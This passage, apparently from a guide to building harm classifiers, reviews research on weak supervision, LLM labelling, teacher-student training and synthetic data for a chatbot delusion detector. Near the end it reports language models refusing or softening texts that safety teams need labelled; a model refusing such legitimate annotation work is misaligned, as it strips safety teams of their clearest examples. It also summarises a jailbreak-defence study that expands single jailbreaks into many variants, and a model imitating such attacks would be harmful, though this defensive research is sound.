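> odds of a violation = prior odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = prior odds × 2.57

If half of all replies are violations, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the reply has a 72% chance of being a violation. If 1% are violations, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the chance is about 2.5%.

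### Why the base rate matters so much

At a base rate of 1%, a reply that all three sources flag has only a 24% chance of being a violation. At a base rate of one in 1,300, the chance is about 2%, because false alarms far outnumber real violations.

A more useful source would almost never flag a harmless reply, even if it missed most violations. Suppose the phrase rule flags 30% of violations and 0.1% of harmless replies. A match then multiplies the odds of a violation by 300, so if 1% of all replies are violations, a reply that matches has about a 75% chance of being one. The team should write narrow rules for positives and let them abstain on everything else.

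When a harm is rare, the label model can also overestimate how reliable its sources are. For example, three useless sources might each flag a random 1% of replies and vote negative on the rest. Any two would agree 98% of the time because both nearly always vote negative, and the formula above would give each an accuracy of 99%. The error comes from assuming that a source is as accurate on positives as on negatives. Dawid-Skene, an older method, avoids this assumption by estimating separate error rates for each class, but it still has few positives to estimate them from.

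The team also needs a figure for the base rate. Fu and colleagues have the user supply it or estimate it from the votes by another method.

### Google's early results

In *Snorkel DryBell*, Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) tested weak supervision at Google on detecting a topic and detecting mentions of a product category, two tasks where positives were rare.

| | Topic | Products |
|---|---|---|
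| Share of positives in the test set | 0.86% | 1.48% |
| Labelling functions | 10 | 8 |
| Unlabelled items | 684,000 | 6.5 million |
| Hand-labelled training examples needed to match the result | about 80,000 | about 12,000 |
| Hand-labelled examples used during development | 11,000 | 14,000 |

One developer wrote the functions for each task. The developers used thousands of hand labels to write the functions and tune the classifier (last row), which weakens the result. For the product task, they used more labels than the functions replaced. If positives were as common in the topic development set as in the test set, the development set contained about 95, more than twice the 40 in the delusion team's set of 80 labels.

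Several of the functions also relied on Google's existing internal models or its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about things and how they relate. When Bach and colleagues kept only the pattern-based rules, the classifier's F1 was 14% lower on topics and 37% lower on products than when they trained it directly on the development set. With all the functions, F1 was 17.5% higher on topics and 5.2% higher on products than that same baseline.

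One of the most useful tools was a topic model that was too coarse to find positives but could label clearly unrelated content as negative. A team building a delusion classifier could similarly use a general topic classifier to rule out recipes and code. The topic model's negative labels may also explain why the label model worked even though it assumed that positives and negatives were equally likely.

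The product task also shows how weak supervision can help when a policy changes. Google had widened the category to include accessories and parts, so the existing negative labels were no longer reliable and someone would have had to relabel or discard them. A team with labelling functions can instead edit the affected functions and rerun them.

### Would a few clean labels do as well?

If a team has to label some examples carefully anyway, it could train on those and skip the rules. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight public datasets and found that recent weak supervision methods depended on clean labels (careful human ones) to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without clean labels, the trained models did no better than the combined votes of the rules. On most of the text and relation classification tasks, training directly on 10 to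 20 clean labels per class matched or beat one of the best weak supervision methods.

They then tried training on the weak labels from the rules before the clean ones. The table shows some of their scores, as listed in *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced the experiments.

| Task | Clean labels per class | Clean only | Weak only | Weak, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
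| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| | 50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Types of question | 5 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| | 50 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| | 50 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

With five clean labels per class, the weak labels still helped a lot, but the more elaborate training methods lost most of their advantage because this simple two-stage approach did about as well. With 50 clean labels per class, the weak labels added almost nothing, and on Yelp they made the result worse.

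Even five labels per class can take a lot of labelling when a harm is rare, because it requires finding five positives. At a rate of one severe case in 1,300 conversations, that would take about 6,500 labels if conversations were labelled at random.

Zhang and colleagues replied that the old benchmarks were too easy, with few classes, fairly even class sizes and carelessly written rules. They built harder tasks and measured how many clean labels ordinary training needed to match weak supervision. It needed more than 1,000 for sorting bank customers' questions and Amazon reviews. Better rules also helped weak supervision. When they rewrote the rules for the chemical task with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience, the number of labels needed to match it rose from about 800 to 1,600. One fix stopped a rule that searched for "not" from matching "notable".

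The two papers' findings differ less than their titles suggest. The banking task has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels is only about 13 per class, close to the 10 to 20 that Zhu and colleagues found. A yes-or-no detector has two classes, so the total of 1,000 is a poor guide to how many labels it would need.

No task in either paper involves detecting harmful content. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' task on unfair contract terms, in which a model sorts sentences from websites' terms of service into eight unfair types and one ordinary type. More than 90% of the sentences belong to one type. A law graduate student wrote the rules using 24 labelled examples.

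With 200 clean labels, a model trained on weak and then clean labels reached an F1 of 0.58, averaged equally over the nine classes. A model trained only on the clean labels reached 0.35, and it still scored lower when all the available clean labels were used. The two models had almost the same accuracy, about 91%, but accuracy barely reflects performance on rare classes. These results are encouraging for weak supervision on rare classes, but unfair terms are far more common in these contracts than severe delusion cases are in chatbot traffic.

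The choice of label model made a large difference on this task. A simple majority vote gave the 0.58, and Dawid-Skene gave 0.57. The method of Fu and colleagues gave 0.35, no better than leaving out the weak labels. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the assumption of equal accuracy on common and rare classes could be part of the reason.

Both papers also trained small classifiers from the BERT family. A team in 2026 can start with a prompted language model that needs neither rules nor training labels, so rules are now useful only if they improve that model's classifications. User reports might improve them, because they contain information that isn't in the chatbot's reply.

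### Rules written by language models

Writing good rules takes someone who understands both the harm and programming. In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write them instead. They gave it a short description of each task and asked for ten small programs, then combined the programs' votes with Snorkel's label model and trained a classifier. For comparison, they also had GPT-3.5 label every item directly.

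The programs gave better results than direct labels on five of eight datasets. For sorting medical papers by type of cancer, accuracy was 97% with programs and 72% with direct labels. On Yelp reviews, it was only 58% with programs and 85% with direct labels. Programs probably do well when a few words, such as the name of a cancer, determine the label. Whether a reply reinforces a delusion depends much more on context, so the Yelp result is the more relevant warning. Accuracy on Yelp rose to 82% when GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the programs.

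Huang and colleagues report that using programs cuts the cost of labelling about 500-fold, because the number of calls to the model depends on the number of programs, not the number of items. But labelling all eight datasets directly with GPT-3.5 would have cost only about $26. An hour of a psychiatrist's time probably costs more than that, so a team would be unwise to accept worse labels to save it. The saving matters more with an expensive model or millions of long conversations. With GPT-4, labelling one set of 7,569 documents directly cost over $1,200, while ten programs cost $0.70.

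Rare classes seem to be harder. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4o some examples from four of their tasks and had it write keyword rules for each. On the contract task, only 15% of the labels from its rules were correct, compared with 91% for the law student's. Labelling every sentence as ordinary would also have been right more than 90% of the time, so GPT-4o's rules must have labelled many ordinary sentences as unfair.

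A few labels can be enough to fix some bad rules. In an example from *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote a spam-filter rule that classed a text message as legitimate if it contained any of several words, including "call" and "message", which are also common in spam. The paper's program finds the smallest set of changes to the rules' votes that would make the rules accurate enough on the labelled examples, then adds conditions to the rules to produce those changes. For instance, a rule that treats "star" as a sign of a good product review might get an exception for reviews that also contain "one".

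With at most 150 labelled examples, these repairs improved accuracy on eight of nine datasets, both for rules written by a language model and for rules from an older program. Half of the labelled examples were ones the original rules had got wrong. Zhu and colleagues also found that clean labels help most when many of them contradict the weak ones. The delusion team could therefore ask its psychiatrists to look for replies that the functions mislabel.

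*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes EXPONA, a system that uses more than keywords. It combines rules written by GPT-4.1 with small classifiers that vote using word frequencies or embeddings, and discards any rule or classifier that does badly on a small labelled set. Classifiers trained on EXPONA's labels generally did better than those trained on labels from earlier rule-writing systems, including Huang and colleagues' programs.

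EXPONA's results are less impressive when compared with a small classifier trained on the same labelled set. Its weighted F1 was higher on ten of eleven datasets and equal on the other, but the median gain was only about 2 points. The largest gain, 16 points, was on YouTube spam, which had only 18 labelled examples. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that weak labels are most useful when clean ones are very scarce.

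### How labelling functions fail

Labelling functions often share mistakes. Suppose a team writes two phrase rules that both look for "awakening" and always vote the same way. Each is right 60% of the time, and a third, independent source is right 90% of the time. Because the two rules always agree, the formula for estimating reliability gives each an accuracy of 100% and the third source only 58%. Real rules rarely overlap this completely, but a prompted model could easily respond to the same mystical vocabulary as a phrase rule and make the same mistake on a fantasy story.

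Snorkel can estimate such correlations and correct for them. A team can also merge rules that nearly always agree, or use a majority vote, which limits how much weight any one rule gets. Majority voting can still fail if many rules share a mistake, but it has often done well. On one dataset of requests to voice assistants, Lam and colleagues got a final F1 of 0.62 with a majority vote and 0.49 with Fu and colleagues' method, which in its basic form assumes the rules are independent. In Li and colleagues' tests, before they repaired the rules, majority voting was 69% accurate, compared with 54–62% for three more complex label models.

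Adding more rules doesn't reliably help either. When Lam and colleagues doubled the number of functions of each kind from 20 to 40, coverage (the share of items that get at least one vote) rose, but label quality fell.

Keyword rules miss implied meaning. One Yelp reviewer complained that a business was closed to the public although its storefront still gave opening hours. The review contained no word such as "terrible" or "rude", and Lam and colleagues found that neither Huang and colleagues' programs nor DataSculpt, another system that has a language model write rules, had a rule that assigned it a label. A chatbot that tells a frightened user "keeping the curtains closed was a sensible precaution" could reinforce the user's belief that they are being watched, without using any phrase on the team's list. People can also switch to coded words once they learn what a filter looks for. Rules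 sometimes flag harmless text too, for instance because it names a religious group.

Low coverage makes these gaps hard to notice. Items without votes usually don't enter the training set, so if no function recognises beliefs about being watched, the training set may contain no examples of them. For one dataset of text messages, 73 rules written by people together covered only 41% of the messages. Ten programs written by GPT-4 covered all of them and led to a slightly better classifier.

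High coverage can also mislead, because a function that votes negative on everything covers every item. For a rare harm, the team should instead check how many known violations get a positive vote. It can run its 40 known positives through the functions and group the missed ones by type of delusion. If most of the missed replies are about surveillance, the team can write a function for those or label more of them by hand.

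## Can a language model do the labelling?

A team can also skip the rules and have a strong language model label a large pool of items, then train a small classifier on those labels. Researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. The teacher could screen real traffic itself, but running it on every chatbot reply would be slow and expensive. For the delusion detector, the work might go like this:

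1. The team gives the teacher the policy and checks its labels against the psychiatrists' gold set.
2. The teacher labels 100,000 chatbot replies.
3. People check some of those labels and correct the mistakes.
4. The team trains the student on the result and tests it on human labels that it kept aside.

Teams differ most in how they handle step 3. With full automation, they skip it. With pre-labelling, a person sees every item with the teacher's suggested label and confirms or changes it. With routing, people label only the doubtful items, and the team accepts the teacher's labels for the rest.

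### How accurate are machine labels?

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and its labels cost less than $0.003 each, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. The tasks included identifying a text's topic and stance, which are probably easier to define than most harms.

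Results for harmful content have been more mixed. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), six language models labelled 97,696 posts about the 2024 US election, and crowd workers labelled a random 1,000 of them. The table shows average agreement (Cohen's kappa) for four of the five categories. The last column compares the majority vote of three models with the majority vote of three people.

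| Category | Two people | Two models | Three models and three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. Perhaps they applied the definitions consistently and the crowd workers were careless, or perhaps the models shared a reading of "hate speech" that most people would reject. The study can't show which, because its only standard is the vote of people who often disagreed with one another. Labelling 1,000 posts cost $8.97 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $1.43 or less with the other models, and would have cost an estimated $130 with one crowd worker. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most expensive model, but it agreed least with people on both conspiracy and hate speech.

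A single agreement figure can also hide a consistent mistake. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared language models' labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain the word "you", and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single crowd worker wrongly flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

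All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested had this bias to some degree, and it was serious enough to change a research finding. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering someone, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise on a sample of the comments. Checking a model's overall agreement with the crowd would not have revealed the problem, because Haiku's ratings matched the crowd's better than those of another model, Gemma, which didn't show the false rise.

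Haiku didn't over-flag "you" in chatbot dialogues, which is encouraging for the delusion detector. But a teacher, like a probe, could still over-flag replies containing words such as "consciousness", so the team should compare the teacher's false positive rates on replies with and without those words.

Some biases affect whole families of models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of older models in which those trained only to follow instructions flagged too little abuse, while those also tuned with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, flagged too much.

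### How a student can beat its teacher

A student model doesn't have to copy all of its teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 replies and gets 200 wrong at random. In any group of similar replies, about 80% have the right label. A student that can't memorise each reply does best by giving the whole group its most common label, which is correct. With enough examples, the student could become more accurate than the teacher.

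Now suppose the 200 mistakes are all replies in which the chatbot implicitly agrees that someone is watching the user, and that the teacher always labels such replies harmless. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the most common label for this group is wrong, so the student learns the mistake. More labels from the same teacher will reinforce it.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a more general condition. A student corrects its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making others. Random mistakes meet this condition because no simple pattern predicts them, whereas the mistaken rule "agreement about surveillance is harmless" is easy to learn. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can also use its earlier training to learn features that the teacher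 can't capture. This helps less when the student is a small classifier and the teacher is one of the best models available.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested both kinds of mistake by deliberately corrupting labels. A small model trained on 2,818 short messages, mostly customer support requests, reached 86.9% accuracy with the original labels.

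| Corrupted labels | Loss of accuracy (points) | Correct labels that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 0.2 | – |
| 20%, at random | 3.4 | about 1,100 |
| 40%, at random | 8.7 | – |
| 20%, each changed to the most easily confused answer | 7.4 | about 455 |

At the same error rate, systematic mistakes lowered the score more than twice as much as random ones. Random mistakes also did more damage when there were fewer correctly labelled examples to offset them. With half the messages, randomly corrupting 20% of the labels lowered the score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4. Each result comes from a single training run, and a language model wrote all the messages, so the figures are rough.

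Language models' labelling mistakes seem to be closer to systematic than random. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that wrong labels from Llama 3 reflected relationships between the classes. Student models pick up such mistakes from their teachers. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports that when a student was trained to find names in text, 79% of the names it missed were in places where its teacher had also made a mistake. The figure for false alarms was 63%, so a larger share of those were the student's own.

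### What students have achieved

The most favourable result comes from a 2025 study of media bias by Horych and colleagues, which Kath and colleagues describe. Three language models voted on labels for 48,330 texts. Classifiers trained on those labels scored 5–9% higher on a correlation measure than the language models themselves, and did about as well as classifiers trained on expert labels.

Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine labels more directly in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*. Their teacher model, Llama 3.3, had an F1 of 0.92 at judging whether tweets described a specific cyber threat. They then trained four small classifiers on different sets of labels.

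| Training labels | F1, range over four students |
|---|---|
| 1,497 from the teacher | 0.90–0.92 |
| 11,451 from the teacher | 0.92–0.93 |
| 1,497 from people | 0.94–0.95 |
| Both the 11,451 and the 1,497 | 0.93–0.95 |

The students performed about as well as their teacher, though they were tested on a different sample of tweets. Testing the candidate teachers and labelling the 11,451 tweets cost less than $0.70 in total. But training on 1,497 human labels worked better than training on nearly eight times as many machine labels. Adding the machine labels to the human ones made three of the four students slightly worse, probably because the teacher's mistakes outnumbered the corrections. Training on the machine labels first and the human ones afterwards, as Zhu and colleagues did with rule-generated labels, might avoid this.

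This was an easy task for a teacher. More than 60% of the hand-labelled tweets were positive, two experts had agreed on the labels with a kappa of 0.89, and the researchers had discarded the tweets the experts disagreed on. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, however, Lu and Smith (2025) found that students trained on LLM labels did worse than those trained on carefully made labels, varied more between training runs, and stopped improving earlier. Removing uncertain labels and combining several students helped only partly.

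### When almost every positive label is wrong

For a rare harm, an accurate teacher can still produce a poor training set. Suppose a teacher catches 80% of severe delusion cases and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. If one conversation in 1,300 is a severe case, a random sample of 130,000 would contain about 100. The teacher would flag 80 of them, along with about 1,300 harmless conversations. Overall, 99% of its labels would be correct, but 94% of its positive labels would be wrong.

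If the false alarms were scattered at random, the student could still learn something useful, because a real case would be 80 times as likely as a harmless conversation to have a positive label. But if most of them were fantasy roleplay, the student would mainly learn to detect fantasy roleplay. People can prevent this by checking the 1,380 or so conversations the teacher flags, which would take 23 hours at a minute each. The 20 missed cases would remain in the training set as negatives, but they would do much less damage there because they would be mixed in with 128,600 other negatives.

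Google faced a similar shortage with advertisements that are offensive only when shown for a particular search. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress" that appears when someone searches for "dresses for 8-year-old graduation". The ad is harmless by itself, so checking ads before they run doesn't catch the problem. Human raters struggled to stay focused and consistent because nearly everything they saw was harmless.

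Google's earlier detector was a small classifier trained only on human labels. Larger versions made the same mistakes, often with higher confidence. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for more positives before turning to machine labels. They linked ads with similar images or landing pages, then spread the "offensive" label from known cases to their neighbours. They found likely offensive ads with different wording this way, and used them to select borderline pairs of searches and ads.

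People labelled several thousand of these pairs, and Google added those labels to the human labels it used to fine-tune its teacher, a version of Gemini. The teacher then labelled billions of pairs, including millions of the borderline ones, and the student trained on the teacher's labels alone. On a human-labelled test set, the student's precision-recall score was more than twice the old detector's. In a live experiment, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% at the same false positive rate.

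A third model, also based on Gemini, judged the live experiment. Google gave it a different design from the teacher's to reduce shared blind spots. When the model and subject experts disagreed on difficult cases, a panel of policy experts sided with the model more often. But if all Gemini models overlook the same kind of offensive pair, the 80% figure wouldn't reflect it. The human-labelled test is better evidence in this respect. Neither test isolates the value of machine labels, because the student also had a wider design than the old detector, and Kumar and colleagues don't report how the student compared with its teacher.

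For the delusion detector, the team could link conversations with similar embeddings and start from its 40 known positives. Google also trained its teacher model on human labels before using it to label anything. A team relying on a prompted model would skip that step.

### Is a vote among models better?

If one teacher makes mistakes, the team could ask three and take the majority label. Suppose each model labels 90% of replies correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

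> 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If the three models made mistakes independently, voting would reduce the mistakes from 100 per 1,000 replies to 28, and unanimous labels would be 99.9% accurate. If the models always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong on the same 100 replies as each model, so the team pays for three sets of labels that are no more accurate than one. Every label is then unanimous, and a tenth of them are wrong.

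Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If φ is the average correlation between two models' mistakes, then *k* models are worth this many independent ones:

> effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

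The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. By the same formula, three models would be equivalent to 1.7, and adding more models could never raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models that agreed would almost always have been right.

One simple way for three models with 90% accuracy to have a correlation of 0.39 is to share a single verdict on 39% of replies and vote independently on the rest. Their majority vote would then be right about 94% of the time, which would still remove over 40% of a single model's mistakes.

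Voting often does no better than the best single model. On Kohli's three datasets, the panel matched the best model on one and was 2.5 and 6.5 points worse on the other two. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote among 15 models and 90.5% for the best one. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

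A team doesn't know in advance which model is best, though, so voting gives some protection against a poor choice. In Kohli's main test, the average model was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72%. Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it differed from the human majority. People disagree about some of those sentences, so part of the correlation between models' errors may come from models sharing a reasonable minority view.

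Different models make a better panel than near-copies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and two versions of a model that differed only in the random start of their training shared more mistakes than different models usually did. On the election posts, Wang and colleagues found that three models from different companies usually agreed slightly better with people than single models did, but five were no better than three. The team could use its gold set to find the best single model, and have several models vote only if the vote does better on that set.

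### Do people correct the labels they check?

Pre-labelling relies on people noticing the teacher's mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers. Five people read each excerpt from a set of community conversations and chose which themes it contained, some with suggestions from a language model and some without.

Without GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. With the suggestions on the screen, they chose 81–87%. The number of excerpts labelled with one rare theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save the workers time. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions helped.

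Testing a model on labels that people made with its suggestions makes the model look much better than it is. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The psychiatrists should therefore label the gold set before they see any model's answers.

The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes were subjective, there was no expert standard, and the workers may have accepted some good suggestions. Trained experts may also defer less. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) made a fairer comparison, in which an expert reviewed labels for teaching conversations without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. The expert clearly preferred the human labels for 15 categories and consistently preferred the model's for 12, including some where trained people regularly missed relevant passages. A team could use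 the same kind of blind review to settle disagreements between its psychiatrists and the teacher model.

### Which labels need checking?

Routing saves time only if the team can tell which labels are doubtful. The simplest method is to have the teacher give a confidence score with each label, but these scores mean very different things from one model to another. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Claude Opus's high-confidence labels matched human labels far more often than its low-confidence ones did. GPT-4o's scores never exceeded 0.9, so a rule that sent everything below 0.9 to people would have sent them all its labels. Gemini Flash gave over 91% of its labels a score of 0.7 or higher, and differences between its scores below 0.9 meant almost nothing.

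Confidence scores may also fail to identify the cases on which people disagree. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' confidence with the spread of five people's ratings of how polite a request was. The correlation was never stronger than 0.14, and where there was a clear relationship, the models were more confident when people disagreed more. A teacher might likewise be confident about a reply on which the psychiatrists disagree, and routing would then never show them that reply.

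The delusion team should therefore have people check a random sample of confident labels as well as the doubtful ones. Confident mistakes are also the most likely to be systematic, so they damage the student most. If the sample shows that the teacher keeps mislabelling replies about surveillance, the team can revise the prompt and relabel the pool. Statistical methods can correct for such mistakes when estimating how common the harm is, but they don't fix the training labels.

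The student's confidence also needs checking. In Khan and Misri's experiment, the student's average confidence was about 7 points above its accuracy with the original labels, but 12 points below when they corrupted 20% of the labels at random. A threshold that suited the teacher may therefore be wrong for the student.

### When the teacher won't answer

Models sometimes refuse to process the texts that a safety team most needs labelled. *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators* (2024) listed refusals among the limitations of LLMs, and newer models still refused some cases in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 test of safety policies. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models refused to edit some hateful political texts, and the researchers removed those texts from their analysis. A team that removed refused texts from its training data would lose some of its clearest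 positive examples.

Refusals can be hard to recognise. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), some arrive as an ordinary apology and others as an error code. DeepSeek's service sometimes returned an "invalid request" error for a correctly formatted request. If the team's program records every failed request as "does not violate", the student will learn to label some of the worst replies as harmless.

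Gaps can also be limited to certain categories. On the election posts, Gemini 2.0 Flash left out about 4% of its answers on hate speech and on satire, but none for the other three categories. Wang and colleagues don't explain why. A model may also soften a text instead of refusing it. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which models asked to explain why a post was toxic left out the toxic expressions, which a student would have needed to learn from.

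The delusion team can record a missing answer as its own category, retry those replies with another model, and send any still unlabelled to people. It should also count missing answers separately for each type of delusion. If the teacher refuses mostly when a user mentions suicide, the student will have fewer examples of the most dangerous conversations to learn from.

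## Can generated examples fill in for missing real ones?

For a new harm, the replies a team has collected may include hardly any violations for a language model to label. The team can also ask a model to write synthetic violations, which let it train a first detector before it has found any real cases. If the team has a few real cases, the model can turn them into hundreds of variants. It can also write matched pairs, in which two items differ only in the feature that makes one of them harmful.

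*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that activation probes are almost always trained on synthetic data, because labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts people most want to monitor.

### A template with varied parts

If a team asks a language model for 500 chatbot replies that reinforce delusions, it will probably get many versions of the same few conversations. A template with varied parts reduces the repetition. Markov and colleagues used one to generate text about self-harm with GPT-3. A program randomly filled in the narrator, the narrator's age, when the events happened, the type of text and the writing level. The template also required an unrelated word, such as "camera", and banned the phrase "self-harm", so the text couldn't just name its topic.

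A template for the delusion detector might have these parts:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| The user's belief | Neighbours are watching; a discovery will change physics; the chatbot is conscious; broadcasts contain messages; a secret mission; a hidden implant |
| How the user holds it | Wondering; convinced; frightened |
| What the reply does | Says the belief is true; adds a reason for it; takes it for granted while helping with a plan |
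| Conversation so far | 2, 10 or 40 messages |
| Tone of the reply | Warm; matter-of-fact; playful; scholarly |
| Word that must appear | Any common noun, such as "kettle" |
| Words to avoid | "Delusion", "awakening", "resonance" |

The first five parts alone give 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 648 combinations. To make negatives, the team can change only the third part, so that the reply sympathises without agreeing, questions the belief or continues a story that the user knows is fiction. If the negatives came from a different template, the detector could learn to recognise the template instead of the harm.

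The label follows from the third part, so the team knows it before the model writes anything. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) requires this for a system that routes legal communications. A program writes a specification for each item and derives the labels from it by fixed rules before a model writes the text. The specifications also help when the policy changes, because the team can search them for the affected examples instead of rereading every example.

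The model doesn't always follow the specification, though. It may refuse, go off topic, or add a disclaimer that makes a "violating" reply harmless. People therefore need to read at least a sample of the replies, and the psychiatrists will disagree about some of them, just as they do about real ones.

### Why generated text both helped and hurt OpenAI

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI could find little public data on self-harm or graphic violence, so they generated texts from templates, had them labelled, and used them to train the first model and the human labellers. After several rounds of active learning, some categories still had very few positive examples. For those, they put existing positives into a prompt to generate similar texts, which people then labelled. They report that this noticeably improved the detector, but they don't give a figure.

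They also generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained and took the labels from the prompts. A generated example counted as positive if its prompt asked for harmful text or contained only harmful examples. Adding this data made the detector worse.

The results are compatible because the two situations differed in how much good data OpenAI already had and in who supplied the labels. Suppose a team has 60,000 carefully labelled items, 3% of them wrong, and adds 120,000 generated items, 20% of them wrong. The combined error rate is then (1,800 + 24,000) ÷ 180,000, or about 14%, and two thirds of the items don't come from real traffic. A team with no labels has no good data to dilute, so even a set with 20% errors could give it a usable first model. Markov and colleagues suspect the same explanation, noting that the earlier studies favouring generated data mostly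 had only a handful of labels. They didn't test the two differences separately, so careful labelling might have made the larger set useful.

Generated data can also affect categories it wasn't meant for. OpenAI generated 69,000 examples from templates, mainly to stop its model from treating identity terms as hateful, and added them to about 90,000 public examples. On real traffic, the precision-recall score rose from 0.59 to 0.78 for sexual content involving minors but fell from 0.17 to 0.09 for graphic violence. A team that adds examples to fix one weakness should retest everything else the detector does.

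### A thousand variants from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a classifier could block new kinds of jailbreak soon after they appeared, using one real example of each. For each of six kinds, they gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it summarise the strategy, then write 1,000 prompts applying it to other harmful requests. They fine-tuned an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.

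Averaged over three chatbots, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6% on versions the researchers had altered in ways absent from the training data. Much of this reduction came from training on the generated variants. Across both test sets, 1.3% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained on the variants, compared with about 12% when it trained only on the original examples, repeated to make a set of the same size.

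Peng and colleagues compared this with several cheaper uses of the same material:

- **Pattern rules.** A language model wrote text patterns that matched the known attacks and variants. With one example of each kind, these cut success on similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the fine-tuned classifier did.
- **Few-shot prompting.** The classifier's prompt included the five most similar known attacks or variants. This coped better with alterations than the patterns did, but blocked fewer attacks than fine-tuning.
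- **Embeddings.** A simple classifier trained on text embeddings also did much worse on altered attacks.

All the methods made the chatbots refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Fine-tuning increased these refusals the least, partly because the researchers reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. Its harmless training prompts also came from the same collection of real conversations as the test prompts, which probably made it look a little better than it would on other traffic.

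A model from 2024 wrote the variants, and some were useless. One should have been a request for a dangerous device but was a request for a way to warn the neighbours in an emergency. The classifier still worked well. The remaining attack success was about 40% lower when the strongest model tested wrote the variants than when the weakest did, though it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

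This result may not carry over fully to delusions. A jailbreak has a recognisable construction that stays the same when the topic changes, but replies that reinforce delusions may share nothing except agreement with something false. A thousand variants of one case about surveillance may do little to help the detector recognise a reply that endorses a supposed breakthrough in physics.

### Detectors trained from a list of rules

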